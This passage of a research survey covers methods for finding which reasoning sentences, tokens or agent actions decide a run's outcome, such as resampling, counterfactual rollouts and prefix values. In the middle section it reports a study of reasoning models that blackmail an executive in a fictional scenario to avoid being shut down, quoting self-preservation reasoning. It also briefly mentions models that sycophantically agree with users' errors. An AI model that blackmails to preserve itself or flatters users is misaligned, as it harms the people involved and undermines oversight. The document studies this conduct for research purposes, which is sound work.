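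They also estimated how likely a model is to finish an answer without sampling a token that would greatly change the outcome. With two possible answers, a great change means shifting about 42 percentage points of probability from one to the other. The average probability of finishing without such a token was between 0.13 and 0.33, depending on the task, which would make most answers quite sensitive to single tokens.

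These figures may exaggerate the fragility. The method weights each completion by its probability, even though probable completions already appear more often in a random sample. A few of the 30 completions can therefore dominate an estimate, and two tokens may by chance appear to lead to different answers. The sudden shifts are better supported, because Bigelow and colleagues still found similar ones in the much larger samples they collected for *Forking Fast*.

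### When the unit is an action

In an agent run, the natural unit is an action such as a tool call, often written in hundreds of tokens. Bisection saves less over actions than over tokens because there are fewer positions to search. In a 64-step run with one jump in value, it needs 8 value estimates instead of 65. Each rollout also requires restoring the environment and running the tools again.

The limit on large jumps still holds if each step includes the observation and each rollout keeps the remaining budget, but some of those jumps may come from lucky or unlucky observations. *TreeHCA* (2026), a training method for agents that search for information, therefore separates the action value from the value of the history. Estimating the action value requires executing the same action several times, whereas evaluating a token requires only one restart point.

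Alternative actions are also harder to count than alternative tokens. A model's next-token probabilities cover every possible next token, but two commands with different wording can do the same thing. Counting them as different actions can make one common choice look like many rare ones. *PivotRL* (2026), from NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, deals with this during training by rewarding any action that a checker accepts, instead of requiring an expert's exact wording.

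*PivotRL* uses "pivot" differently, to mean a turn at which some sampled actions pass the checker and others fail. In preliminary tests, 71% of randomly chosen turns had no such mix, so the model could learn nothing from them. The checker tests only whether an action is acceptable at that turn, so a pivot can have little effect on the final outcome. Training on pivots beat imitating the same expert runs on three of four agent benchmarks. On the fourth, SWE-benchVerified, which consists of real software bugs, it scored 32.7%, against 37.4% for imitation.

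*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original idea by using final outcomes. The method starts from an 8-billion-parameter agent's failed runs on research tasks that involve web searches and files. At each step, a stronger model proposes five alternative actions, and a language model scores them along with the original. If the original action scores low and an alternative scores high, the agent continues from the alternative to the end of the task. If the agent then succeeds, the two actions become a DPO pair.

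This training used 16% of the steps and raised the agent's score on 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, by 37%, to 49.5%. However, the method is a weak way to locate pivotal steps, because one success after one failure may be luck. Suppose the agent has a 0.3 chance of success whichever action it takes. If it tries each of the five alternatives once, at least one will succeed 83% of the time, and the step will count as critical even though the choice made no difference. Repeated rollouts after both the original action and the alternative would distinguish luck from a real difference between the actions.

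## Resampling reasoning steps and actions

Researchers test whether a step mattered by comparing runs that contain it with runs that don't. The result depends on what replaces the step and on what the agent is allowed to do afterwards, so the same step can look decisive in one test and irrelevant in another.

### Four tests of a reasoning step

Suppose a model writes the sentences $S_1$ to $S_M$ and then gives an answer. Let $P_i$ be the distribution of final answers when the model continues reasoning from just after $S_i$, and let $F_i$ be the distribution when it must answer immediately after $S_i$. When the model continues from just before $S_i$, it writes new sentences $T_i, T_{i+1}, \ldots$. The symbol $\not\approx$ means that two sentences differ in meaning.

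| Test | What the researcher does | Importance of $S_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Makes the model answer at once, before and after $S_i$ | $D(F_{i-1}\parallel F_i)$ |
| Resampling | Lets the model continue freely from before and after $S_i$ | $D(P_{i-1}\parallel P_i)$ |
| Counterfactual | Does the same, but keeps only continuations from before $S_i$ that start with a different idea | $D(P_{i-1}[\,\cdot\mid T_i\not\approx S_i]\parallel P_i)$ |
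| Counterfactual++ | Keeps the idea in $S_i$ out of the whole continuation | $D(P_{i-1}[\,\cdot\mid T_j\not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j\ge i]\parallel P_i)$ |

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$D(P\parallel Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so it doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) compared the first three measures, and *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) added the fourth.

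Suppose the calendar agent writes that the bug could be in the code that formats times, and then succeeds 80% of the time. From the same point, it has this idea in 80% of continuations. In the other 20% it writes something else, but it returns to the idea later in three cases out of four and then also succeeds 80% of the time. If the idea never appears, it succeeds only 10% of the time. With these invented numbers, the four tests give very different results:

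| Test | Success without the sentence | Success with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling | 0.765 | 0.80 | 0.035 |
| Counterfactual | 0.625 | 0.80 | 0.175 |
| Counterfactual++ | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Forced answering gives zero because the agent has not yet written a fix. Resampling gives a small difference because the agent would usually have had the idea anyway. The counterfactual test gives a moderate difference because the agent often has the idea later. Only the last test shows that the agent rarely succeeds without the idea.

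### Planning sentences and calculations

Forced answering takes little compute because the model skips the rest of its reasoning. For multiple-choice questions, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reads off the model's probabilities for the four options. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that forced answering cuts compute by a factor of 50 to 70 for a forecasting model. That model's forced answer matched its most common answer after full reasoning on 67% of questions.

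The forced-answer test fails when the model still has necessary work to do. Bogdan and colleagues describe a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four binary digits for each of the five 6s, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary. At sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. Forced answers did not show this change. Their accuracy was zero because the model had not yet done the conversion.

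This example comes from an experiment on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on outputs of its larger R1. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each, averaging 144 sentences per solution. They ran 100 rollouts from every sentence and analysed only the sentences before the point where over 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

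A language model then sorted the sentences by function. Calculations had the largest effect with forced answers, but plans and expressions of uncertainty, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern on the same problems. A plausible explanation is that a plan determines which calculations follow, and the model then carries them out in nearly every continuation.

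Noise alone makes $D$ positive. With two equally likely answers and 100 rollouts on each side, this bias is about 0.01, but it rises to about 0.055 if only 10 of the rollouts on one side begin with a different idea. Replacements for calculations differ in meaning less often than replacements for plans, so the bias inflates the importance of calculations more than that of plans, which works against the main finding.

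The test for different meanings may have the opposite effect and understate the importance of calculations. It uses a small text-embedding model and counts two sentences as different if their similarity is below 0.8. Two lines of arithmetic that differ by one digit could easily count as the same, and the test would then discard the continuations where the calculation went wrong.

The same rollouts show how one sentence affects later ones. In a wrong solution to a problem about page numbers, the model wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That sentence raised the probability of four later checking sentences by 0.25 to 0.32 each. The final answer was still wrong, so a sentence can strongly affect the reasoning without correcting the answer.

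### When removed content comes back

Macar and colleagues measure how hard it is to keep an idea out of a model's reasoning. Their procedure for a sentence $S_i$ is:

1. Resample the reasoning from $S_i$ onwards.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to $S_i$.
3. If it is similar enough, resample from that sentence and repeat step 2.
4. Stop when the idea no longer appears, or after a fixed number of attempts.

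The number of times the idea comes back is the sentence's resilience. The continuations without the idea supply the data for counterfactual++ importance.

They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts from every sentence. Ordinary counterfactual importance was about equal across all categories of sentence. Counterfactual++ importance was noticeably higher for planning sentences and almost zero for statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival". These statements also disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, the lowest resilience of any category.

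Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements are closer to rationalizations than to causes of the blackmail. The statements' importance scores are about 0.001 to 0.003, which is less than noise alone would produce if the outcome were still undecided. Many of the statements therefore probably came when nearly every continuation already ended the same way, so no sentence could have scored highly. A separate test supports the conclusion better, because inserting self-preservation statements into the reasoning hardly changed the blackmail rate.

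Counterfactual++ importance also has a selection problem. If an idea keeps returning until the procedure reaches its limit, the comparison excludes that continuation. The remaining continuations may differ in other ways, such as being shorter, and those differences may account for part of the measured effect.

### Replacements the model would write itself

A researcher can also write a replacement by hand, but it may have little effect if it is unlike what the model would write. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives into the blackmail reasoning. Some were handwritten or taken from other reasoning, and the model generated the others at that point. The model's own sentences changed behaviour far more, in some cases eliminating blackmail. They had no visible effect on the next few lines in 11% of cases, compared with 25% to 28% for the other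 sentences.

The order was different on mathematics problems, where the model's own sentences had no visible local effect in 32% of cases, compared with 9% for handwritten ones. This may be because a handwritten doubt about a calculation makes sense in almost any solution, while a doubt about a plan has to fit that plan.

Editing a model's reasoning can also cause the model to repair it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that models often recover from edited reasoning by expressing doubt and reconsidering. Inserting irrelevant but harmless text more than tripled the length of the reasoning, wherever the text was placed. Such edits partly measure how well a model repairs its reasoning, so they are a poor way to judge what the original sentence contributed.

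### A prefix or a fresh start

A high success rate from a prefix does not show that the reasoning in it was especially valuable. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested this with two small models on 89 mathematics problems. He cut each solution at several points and gave the model 1,024 tokens of further reasoning from each cut. The success rate often jumped partway through a solution. But with 4,096 tokens, one model solved some of the same problems from a prefix of only 16 tokens, so the jump had come where the remaining work first fitted within the smaller budget.

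Bulut therefore compared each prefix with fresh attempts that used the same total number of tokens. The prefix had a large advantage that a 4,096-token fresh start could not match in only one of 178 combinations of problem and model. A large advantage was strictly defined as a success rate at least 0.5 higher, and each rate came from only four attempts. In the nine cases where he could match the budgets exactly for long prefixes, continuing always had a higher success rate than starting again, by a median of 0.31. The earlier reasoning usually saved work, but a longer fresh attempt could often do as well.

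### Swapping one action

For agents, He and colleagues define the effect of replacing action $a$ with action $a'$ as

$$\theta_t(a,a')=\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{a'}-Y_a\mid h_{t-1}\big]$$

Here $Y_a$ is the outcome if the agent takes action $a$ at step $t$ and then continues as usual. The history $h_{t-1}$ is the same as in the original run, so $Y_a$ is specific to this agent in this situation.

Ordinary continuations from the prefix can estimate this effect under three assumptions:

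1. The recorded history contains everything that the agent's choice depends on.
2. The randomness in the agent's choice is independent of the task's difficulty and of later randomness.
3. Repeating an action in the same state gives the same observation.

The choice between $a$ and $a'$ then works like random assignment in an experiment, so researchers can compare the continuations in which the agent chose $a$ with those in which it chose $a'$.

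The comparison also requires the agent to choose each action some of the time. He and colleagues checked ten points in three runs and found that at five of them the agent took the same action in every replay. They made only four to six replays at each point, so they may have missed less likely actions at some of these points. An action with a probability of 0.2 has a 41% chance of not appearing in four replays.

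Where the agent always acts the same way, they substitute another action and let the agent continue. This requires a fourth assumption, that a slightly more random version of the agent might have taken the new action. Some of their substitutes open a file that belongs to the correct answer, and an agent with no reason to suspect that file might never open it.

The two methods' scores also mean different things, because ordinary replay compares the agent's action with its average choice, while forced substitution compares it with one particular alternative. He et al. also reverse the order of subtraction between the two, so a harmful action has a negative score under ordinary replay and a positive one under forced substitution.

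*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed runs, uses a looser test. It counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one replacement leads to success. A language model given information about how the run failed writes the replacements, so a success may show that a well-informed correction could have saved the run, even if the agent would not have produced one itself.

After a substitution, only the outcomes of the two runs are easy to compare. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), web agents that had to avoid their original first action chose the same next action as before only 28% of the time. They had also reached considerably different pages, so comparing the runs step by step would have made little sense.

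### Separating actions from observations

He et al. split each change in prefix value into an action part and an observation part, which correspond to the advantage and the luck term in a value drop. They suggest improving planning when the action part is bad and tools when the observation part is bad. But if an action always returns the same observation, as in their replay tests, the observation part is zero. The effect of a tool that always returns a useless result would then appear only in the action part.

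To test whether an observation mattered, we have to change it while keeping the action. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) did this for an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They deleted one document at a time from what the agent read and reran the rest of the search. For a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, one document gave only the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but without it the agent could not search for her party.

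Across 23,322 deletions, 35.7% of the documents helped the agent but did not help a model that read them alone with the question. A document counted as helpful if deleting it made the answer, the next search or the number of searches worse on balance. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran each deletion only once, without random sampling. Even a trivial change to the text can make such an agent take different steps, so some of these documents may have had no particular value.

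### What 1,901 continuations could locate

He et al. tested their method on an agent built on GPT-5.5 that had to find the files relevant to a software bug. They measured the share of the correct files it found, because a simple success score left less room for change. In each of 38 tasks, they chose five evenly spaced prefixes, 190 in total, and ran eight continuations from each prefix. Including the other runs in the experiment, they ran 1,901 continuations over 12.7 hours.

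No single step showed a reliable effect. About 5.3% of the 190 estimated effects had a p-value below 0.05, close to the 5% expected by chance. None remained significant after a correction for multiple tests that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10%.

Eight continuations are too few for this purpose. For one real effect among 190 to survive the correction by itself, its p-value must be below about 0.0005. If each run either succeeded or failed, eight successes in eight runs on one side and none in eight on the other would pass, but seven in eight against none in eight would not.

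The tasks also had little room for pivotal steps, since repeated runs of the same task had an outcome variance of only 0.049. Under the limit on large jumps, a run can contain on average at most about 1.2 steps that change the expected score by 0.2 or more. At half of the measured points, all eight continuations had the same score.

He and colleagues conclude that uncertainty depends mainly on the task, not on individual steps. The task explained 64% of the remaining variation in how much the continuations differed, compared with 20% expected by chance, while position in the run explained very little. This shows that some tasks are less predictable than others, but an unpredictable task may still contain a decisive step. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that eight continuations per prefix cannot locate decisive steps in fairly predictable tasks.

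### Judges who see the whole run

Researchers often ask a language model to read a run and name the step that determined the result. In a study by He and colleagues, one model judged each of 70 runs twice, once in full with the outcome and once with only the first 60% of the steps and no outcome. It chose a later step with the full run than with the partial run in 59 cases, and the same step in 10. On average, the chosen step was 21% of the way through the run when the model saw the partial version and 75% when it saw the full one.

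Some of this shift is unavoidable, because a judge that sees only the first 60% of a run cannot choose a later step. With the full run visible, a judge that picked steps at random would move its average choice from 30% to 50% of the way through the run, a shift of 20 percentage points. One that always picked the last visible step would move from 60% to 100%, a shift of 40 points. The observed shift of 54 points is larger than both. Two other judge models also moved their choices later.

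He and colleagues attribute the shift to the judge seeing what happened afterwards. A later step may reveal or repeat a mistake without having caused it. When the judge saw the full run, it chose a step that opened or revealed a correct file 90% of the time, compared with 41% of all steps that did so. It was good at finding relevant steps, but a relevant step may not have changed the outcome.

### Why a necessary step can score zero

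A step that the agent always takes leaves the prefix value unchanged, even if success depends on it. For example, success may require opening the formatting file, but if the agent opens it every time, resampling shows no effect. Forcing a different action can reveal the effect, unless the agent opens the file soon afterwards, in which case the researcher must block the file for the rest of the run.

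Two steps can also give the agent the same information, such as a search result and a code comment that both show where the bug is. Removing either leaves the other, so both score zero, though the agent would fail if both were removed. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), a study of models that agree with users' mistakes, reports a related pattern. At its threshold for high importance, 87% of the reasoning traces that ended in agreement with the user had at least one highly important sentence, compared with 13% of those that ended in the right answer. The paper attributes this to correct reasoning containing several steps that reinforce one another. Another possible reason is that if the right answer was already likely, no single sentence could raise its probability much.

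Failures with joint causes raise a similar problem. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses an artificial example in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. If each goes wrong 30% of the time, the chance of success starts at 0.91, falls to 0.70 after the first error and reaches zero after the second. The drops in value are 0.21 and 0.70, so the later error gets most of the blame, although both errors are equally necessary for the failure.

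The Shapley value divides the blame between the steps in a way that doesn't depend on the order in which they are resampled. It averages a step's effect over the case where the other step keeps its error and the case where the agent chooses that other step afresh. Each step gets $(0.21+0.70)/2=0.455$. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and almost zero for an irrelevant third step. The number of combinations of kept and resampled steps doubles with every added step, so a long run requires random sampling of the combinations and many more rollouts.

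Shah also scores single steps, with a rule that can pick a different step from the one with the largest value drop. The program resamples a step and everything after it, then compares the results with the original failure. In a failed run, a step's score is therefore the prefix value before it, and the rule picks the latest step whose score is clearly above zero. In the calendar run, with enough rollouts, the rule would pick the submission at step 5, when the agent still had a 0.10 chance of success, even though the bad edit at step 3 lowered the value by 0.45.

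Finally, a large influence can be spread over many small steps. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and chose reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer portions of this reasoning into prompts without the hint. The probability of the wrong answer usually rose gradually, so testing single sentences would show little effect even though the reasoning as a whole had a strong one.

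### Choosing an intervention

| Question | Intervention | What a low score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| What would the model answer now? | Force an answer before and after the step | A plan that pays off later |
| Did the step change this agent's chance of success? | Run continuations from before and after it | A necessary step that the agent always takes |
| Did it matter that the idea came at this point? | Compare continuations that start with a different idea | An idea that comes back later |
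| Does the agent need the idea at all? | Resample each time the idea returns | Another idea that does the same job |
| Is the prefix better than a fresh start? | Compare it with new runs of the same total length | Work the prefix saved, if the threshold is strict |
| Was one action better than another? | Execute each from the same prefix and run repeated continuations | A mistake from which the agent recovers |
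| Did an observation matter? | Change or remove it and keep the action | The same information from another source |
| Did several steps cause the result together? | Resample them separately and in combination | Causes outside the steps tested |

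## When in a run success is settled

A curve of prefix values can show when an agent lost a task, but many outcomes are almost certain before the agent's first step. Shen and colleagues ran a coding agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, eight times on each of 150 real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The agent fixed 77 bugs in all eight runs and 28 in none.

### Before the first step

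The table gives the full counts, along with those for a weaker agent built on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

| Successes out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, stronger agent | 28 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 77 |
| Bugs, weaker agent | 65 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

These counts are enough to estimate how much of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between tasks. If task $i$ has pass rate $p_i$ and the average pass rate is $\bar p$, the variance of a single run's outcome is

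$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ is the variance between tasks, and the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is the variance between runs of the same task. Eight runs give only a rough estimate of a pass rate. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.9 on a task will succeed in all eight runs 43% of the time, and setting $p_i$ to 1 for that task would understate the variance between runs. For a task with $k$ successes, $k(8-k)/56$ estimates $p_i(1-p_i)$ without this bias.

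The stronger agent's average pass rate is 0.683, which gives a total variance of 0.216. Differences between runs of the same task account for 0.054 of this, so about 75% of the variance is between tasks. For the weaker agent, the total variance is 0.224 and the within-task variance is 0.095, so about 58% is between tasks. Since both agents worked on the same 150 bugs, the between-task share depends on the agent as well as the tasks.

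The variance within tasks also limits how many steps in a run can have a large effect. By the martingale result for pivotal tokens, the squared changes in prefix value during a run add up to this variance on average. Runs by the stronger agent can therefore average at most $0.054/0.2^2 \approx 1.4$ steps that change the chance of success by 0.2 or more. For the weaker agent, the limit is about 2.4.

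### Which failures have curves

The stronger agent failed 380 of its 1,200 runs. Of these failures, 224 were on bugs it never fixed and 56 were on bugs it fixed in only one of eight runs, so they had little chance of success from the start. Another 16 were on bugs it fixed in seven of eight runs. Shen and colleagues drew their sample from the remaining 84, which were on the 21 bugs the agent fixed two to six times.

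The sample included at most three failed runs per bug and was balanced between shorter runs that submitted a fix, longer runs that submitted a fix, and runs that hit the 100-step limit. Dropping runs that did not replay correctly left curves for 47 runs on 18 bugs.

The curves therefore come from only 22% of this agent's failures. They also leave out all successful runs, so they cannot show which steps made a run succeed, or how often an agent recovers from a position that usually leads to failure.

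Luck also affected the selection, because an agent with a low pass rate will sometimes succeed twice in eight attempts. The fitted curve starts at 0.15 or below in seven of the 47 runs.

### When the loss came

The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. In the published data, the first edit comes 46% of the way through a run on average, so if decisive steps fell at random, only about 22 runs would be lost at or before that point.

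The kind of action is less informative. Reads, such as opening or searching a file, made up 81% of the decisive steps but also 75% of all steps, a difference of about three runs in a sample of 47. Only 6% of the decisive steps were edits.

The point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step, but at least 30 steps after it in a quarter of the runs. The median point of no return was 48% of the way through the run. In 23 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success was certified as below 0.15 before the agent had changed any code. In six of those 23, the chance had started at 0.15 or below.

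Explicit signs of failure, such as a failing test, usually came too late to help. The agent saw at least one after its first edit in 40 of the 47 runs, and in 24 of those 40, the first one came after the point of no return.

These positions are approximate for any single run because the sampling schedule found the exact largest drop in only 28% of simulations. The measured prefixes are also twice as dense in the first 50 steps as in later steps, so drops due to chance can appear at more places early in a run. The point of no return is better evidence of early loss because it does not depend on finding the largest drop.

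The median decisive step came 24% of the way through the 29 runs that submitted a fix and 44% of the way through the 18 that hit the step limit. Some of the late drops in the latter group probably happened because the agent was running out of steps.

### Cliffs and erosion

Shen and colleagues separate cliffs, which are sudden losses, from gradual erosions by the concentration of the loss:

$$C=\frac{\max_t \Delta_t^+}{\sum_t \Delta_t^+}, \qquad \Delta_t^+=\max(\Delta_t,0)$$

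A run is a cliff if its concentration $C$, measured on the monotone fit, is at least 0.5, and an erosion if it is lower. By this rule, 17 of the runs were cliffs and 30 were erosions, and the median concentration was 0.39. The point of no return came a median of two steps after the decisive step in cliffs and 13 in erosions.

The table tracks one run of each kind. The cliff run involves a subfigure-spacing bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, and the erosion run involves a bug in SymPy, an algebra library.

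| Run | After step | What the agent had just done | Continuations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0 | Nothing yet | 0 of 16 |
| Cliff | 5 | Read the class that defines subfigures | 9 of 32 |
| Cliff | 6 | Searched for a different class, thinking that it must handle the spacing | 0 of 32 |
| Cliff | 17 | Stated the wrong diagnosis in full | 1 of 16 |
| Cliff | 49 | Ran a test that passed | 0 of 16 |
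| Erosion | 0 | Nothing yet | 10 of 16 |
| Erosion | 5 | Explored the code | 6 of 8 |
| Erosion | 7 | Decided that a function called `cancel()` was producing invalid numbers | 20 of 32 |
| Erosion | 30 | Continued to pursue that idea | 1 of 16 |
| Erosion | 34 | Applied the fix | 0 of 16 |

In the Matplotlib run, the search at step 6 changed no files, and the agent did not edit anything until step 23. The loss came from the thought behind the search, which stayed in the agent's history and presumably shaped every continuation. Reading the right class at step 5 may have raised the agent's chances, but the monotone fit averages out that rise and starts at 0.18.

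The SymPy run has no comparable moment. Its largest drop in value was only about 0.12, at step 6, one step before the agent settled on the idea it then pursued, so calling that step decisive explains very little about the failure. The value was still about 0.38 at step 17, and the run reached the point of no return at step 28.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the decisive step is usually the one where the agent adopts a wrong diagnosis. They closely read four runs, including these two, so the pattern is plausible, but they did not measure how often it occurs. In a third run, on a bug in the Requests library, the agent blamed a proxy failure on a Python security fix at step 24 and wrote a script to test the idea at step 25. The share of successful continuations fell from 6 of 16 before step 25 to 2 of 24 after it, so this drop came after the agent had already stated the idea.

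The counts of cliffs and erosions also depend on the cut-off. Four of the 17 cliffs have a concentration that rounds to 0.50, and two erosions have concentrations of 0.48 and 0.49. Concentration does not measure the size of the loss. In four cliffs the agent began with a chance of success of 0.12 or less, so its largest drop was at most 0.06, while some erosions contain a drop of more than 0.25.

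### A weaker agent

Shen and colleagues repeated the measurement on 60 failed runs by the weaker agent, from 33 bugs. Twenty runs were cliffs and 40 were erosions, and the decisive step came at a median of 27% of the way through the run. These results look similar to the earlier ones, but the point of no return came later, a median of 19 steps after the decisive step.

Nine of the 20 cliffs occurred at the last step, when the agent submitted its work. Just before it submitted, its chance of success ranged from 0.41 to 0.91, so many continuations from the same files succeeded. This suggests that the submission was premature or went wrong in some other way. None of the stronger agent's runs ended like this.

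The early losses are harder to interpret because this agent often ran out of steps. When Shen and colleagues measured ten runs again with the full budget, the decisive step moved later in all of them, from step 6 to step 100 in one run and from step 26 to step 100 in another.

Those two shifts partly follow from how the curve is built. It always ends at zero because the original run failed, so if the agent could still succeed from step 99 with 100 new steps, the remaining drop has to appear at step 100. Even so, the shifts show that many of these runs could still have succeeded from the step first identified as decisive if the agent had been given more steps. For this agent, an early decisive step often means that too few steps remained for it to finish at its slow pace.

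### When a single decision settles

Rollouts from an agent's prefixes show when the outcome of a whole run settles. A related measurement shows when the agent settles on a single action during the reasoning before it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a small text maze where it had to collect a key and open a door. They cut the reasoning before each move at up to 80 points, added text that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probabilities of the four possible moves. They define commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes.

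Across 1,276 decisions, the model committed to a move a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning, with a median of 524 tokens left. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before commitment. The median commitment point was 32% in the shortest quarter of reasoning traces and 60% in the longest.

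Some early commitments reflect the model's initial guess. Before any reasoning, the model gave "right" an average probability of 0.66 in decisions where it eventually moved right, and gave "down" an average of 0.14 in decisions where it eventually moved down. It committed 39% of the way through its reasoning when it moved right and 61% of the way through when it moved down.

The 49% measures something different from the 48% at which the coding runs reached the point of no return, though the two are close. A rollout lets the model finish its reasoning, so a prefix value can settle while forced answers are still wrong, as they were for the model counting binary digits.

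A forced answer can also look settled when it is not. When the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preferred move still had an 8.9% chance of changing later. When Okcu and colleagues added one sentence asserting that the second-choice move was correct, the preferred move changed in 62.5% of cases where the eventual move had a probability of at least 0.95. Commitment is therefore specific to the reasoning the model wrote, and a different next sentence could still have changed the move.

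Commitment to a move also doesn't mean the move was good. The preferred move was optimal at only 77% of the tested points. Even a bad move in a maze rarely determines whether the agent completes the task, because the agent can usually walk back.

### Robots, browsers and desktops

The closest comparison outside coding is a study of simulated robot arms. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined 66 failures on altered versions of standard tasks. Only 14 had a recoverable checkpoint, meaning one from which the estimated chance of success was at least 0.5. The last such checkpoint came at a median of step 44 out of 220, typically just after the first attempt to grasp an object. The other 52 failures had none, even at the start of the run, much like the coding tasks that the agent almost never solved.

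Whether a failed run has a recoverable checkpoint seems to depend on what caused the failure. On ordinary tasks, when the researchers made the same robot policy fail by adding moderate random disturbances to its movements, 50 of 51 failures had one. With stronger disturbances, 51 of 87 did.

A different response could also save some runs that the policy would have lost. In the 66 altered-task failures, a fixed routine had the arm pause, release any object it was holding and pull back before the policy resumed. With this routine, the number of runs with a recoverable checkpoint rose from 14 to 33, and the median last recoverable checkpoint moved to step 64. A run that one policy can no longer complete can therefore still be physically recoverable.

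Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, studied another robot policy and defined the point of no return as the earliest tested point after which estimated success stays at or below 0.1. They ran only four continuations from each point, so a point met this threshold only if all four failed. Four failures out of four are compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.53, although the rule is stricter than this suggests because all continuations from every later tested point must fail too.

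The step limit also had a strong effect here. Continuations with fewer than 100 steps left succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 23% for those with 200 left. Rogers and colleagues therefore excluded points of no return after step 420 of 520 when they tested early warnings.

Like one of the policies in *RESCUE*, the original policy was deterministic, so the continuations came from a slightly different version that sampled its actions at random. In one run, the original policy was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207, but the sampled version sometimes got free, so the run's measured point of no return came later.

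*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) defines the point of no return for web agents as the first step after which even the shortest way to finish no longer fits in the remaining budget. An agent that wanders between pages eventually reaches this point, even if it never makes a clear mistake. In the calendar run, the point of no return would be the submission at step 5. The bad edit at step 3 would not count, because a perfect agent could still undo it and fix the right file in the seven steps left. This definition identifies when a task became impossible for any agent, while a prefix value shows when a particular agent became unlikely to finish it.

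*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of the same web task without using rollouts, and marks the last state they share before diverging, called the bifurcation point. For every agent tested, the most common action at the first divergence was inspecting the page. Similarly, many of the decisive steps in coding are reads. But the first difference between two runs may not be the one that mattered, since an agent may take a different route and still have the same chance of success.

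Desktop tasks provide some evidence that early steps can help even in runs that later fail. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park et al., 2026) studied failed runs by an agent using a mouse and keyboard. The researchers used a language model to label the first error in each run, then restarted the agent either just before that error or from the beginning. With the same number of attempts, restarting just before the error succeeded more often, especially when only a few attempts were allowed. The steps before the error had therefore left the agent better off than a fresh start. The researchers did not measure the chance of success throughout each run, so we don't know how much it later fell or when.

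## Whether cheaper signals can replace rollouts

Measuring the curve of one failed run takes hundreds of continuations, and each can last dozens of steps. Four signals that need less computation might replace them: a judge who reads the transcript, the agent's own uncertainty, a model trained to predict outcomes, and a simple rule such as blaming the first edit. Their usefulness depends on the aim, because a signal can predict which runs will fail without showing where they went wrong, and the step where a run went wrong may not be the best place to help the agent.

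### How people label mistakes

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, a set of 184 labelled failures by teams of language-model agents. They call an error decisive if correcting it and every later action would turn the failure into a success, and they label the earliest such error. This rule nearly always picks the first mistake, because any solvable task would end in success if every action from that point on were correct. When a curve is measured, by contrast, the same fallible agent continues after each step.

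Zhang and colleagues had three experts make these labels by reading the logs, without rerunning any agents. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated methods, using models from early 2025 or before, identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark, Traverse, which contains 1,423 runs by coding, terminal and data-analysis agents. A step counts as an error if it is a decision and not just a reading of the environment, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Two annotators look for the first such step, and a third settles disagreements. Their agreement on the step was 0.73,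 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of six language-model judges found the exact step in 26.8% of failed runs on software bugs and 32.3% on terminal tasks. About 43% of the failed runs studied had no single first mistake.

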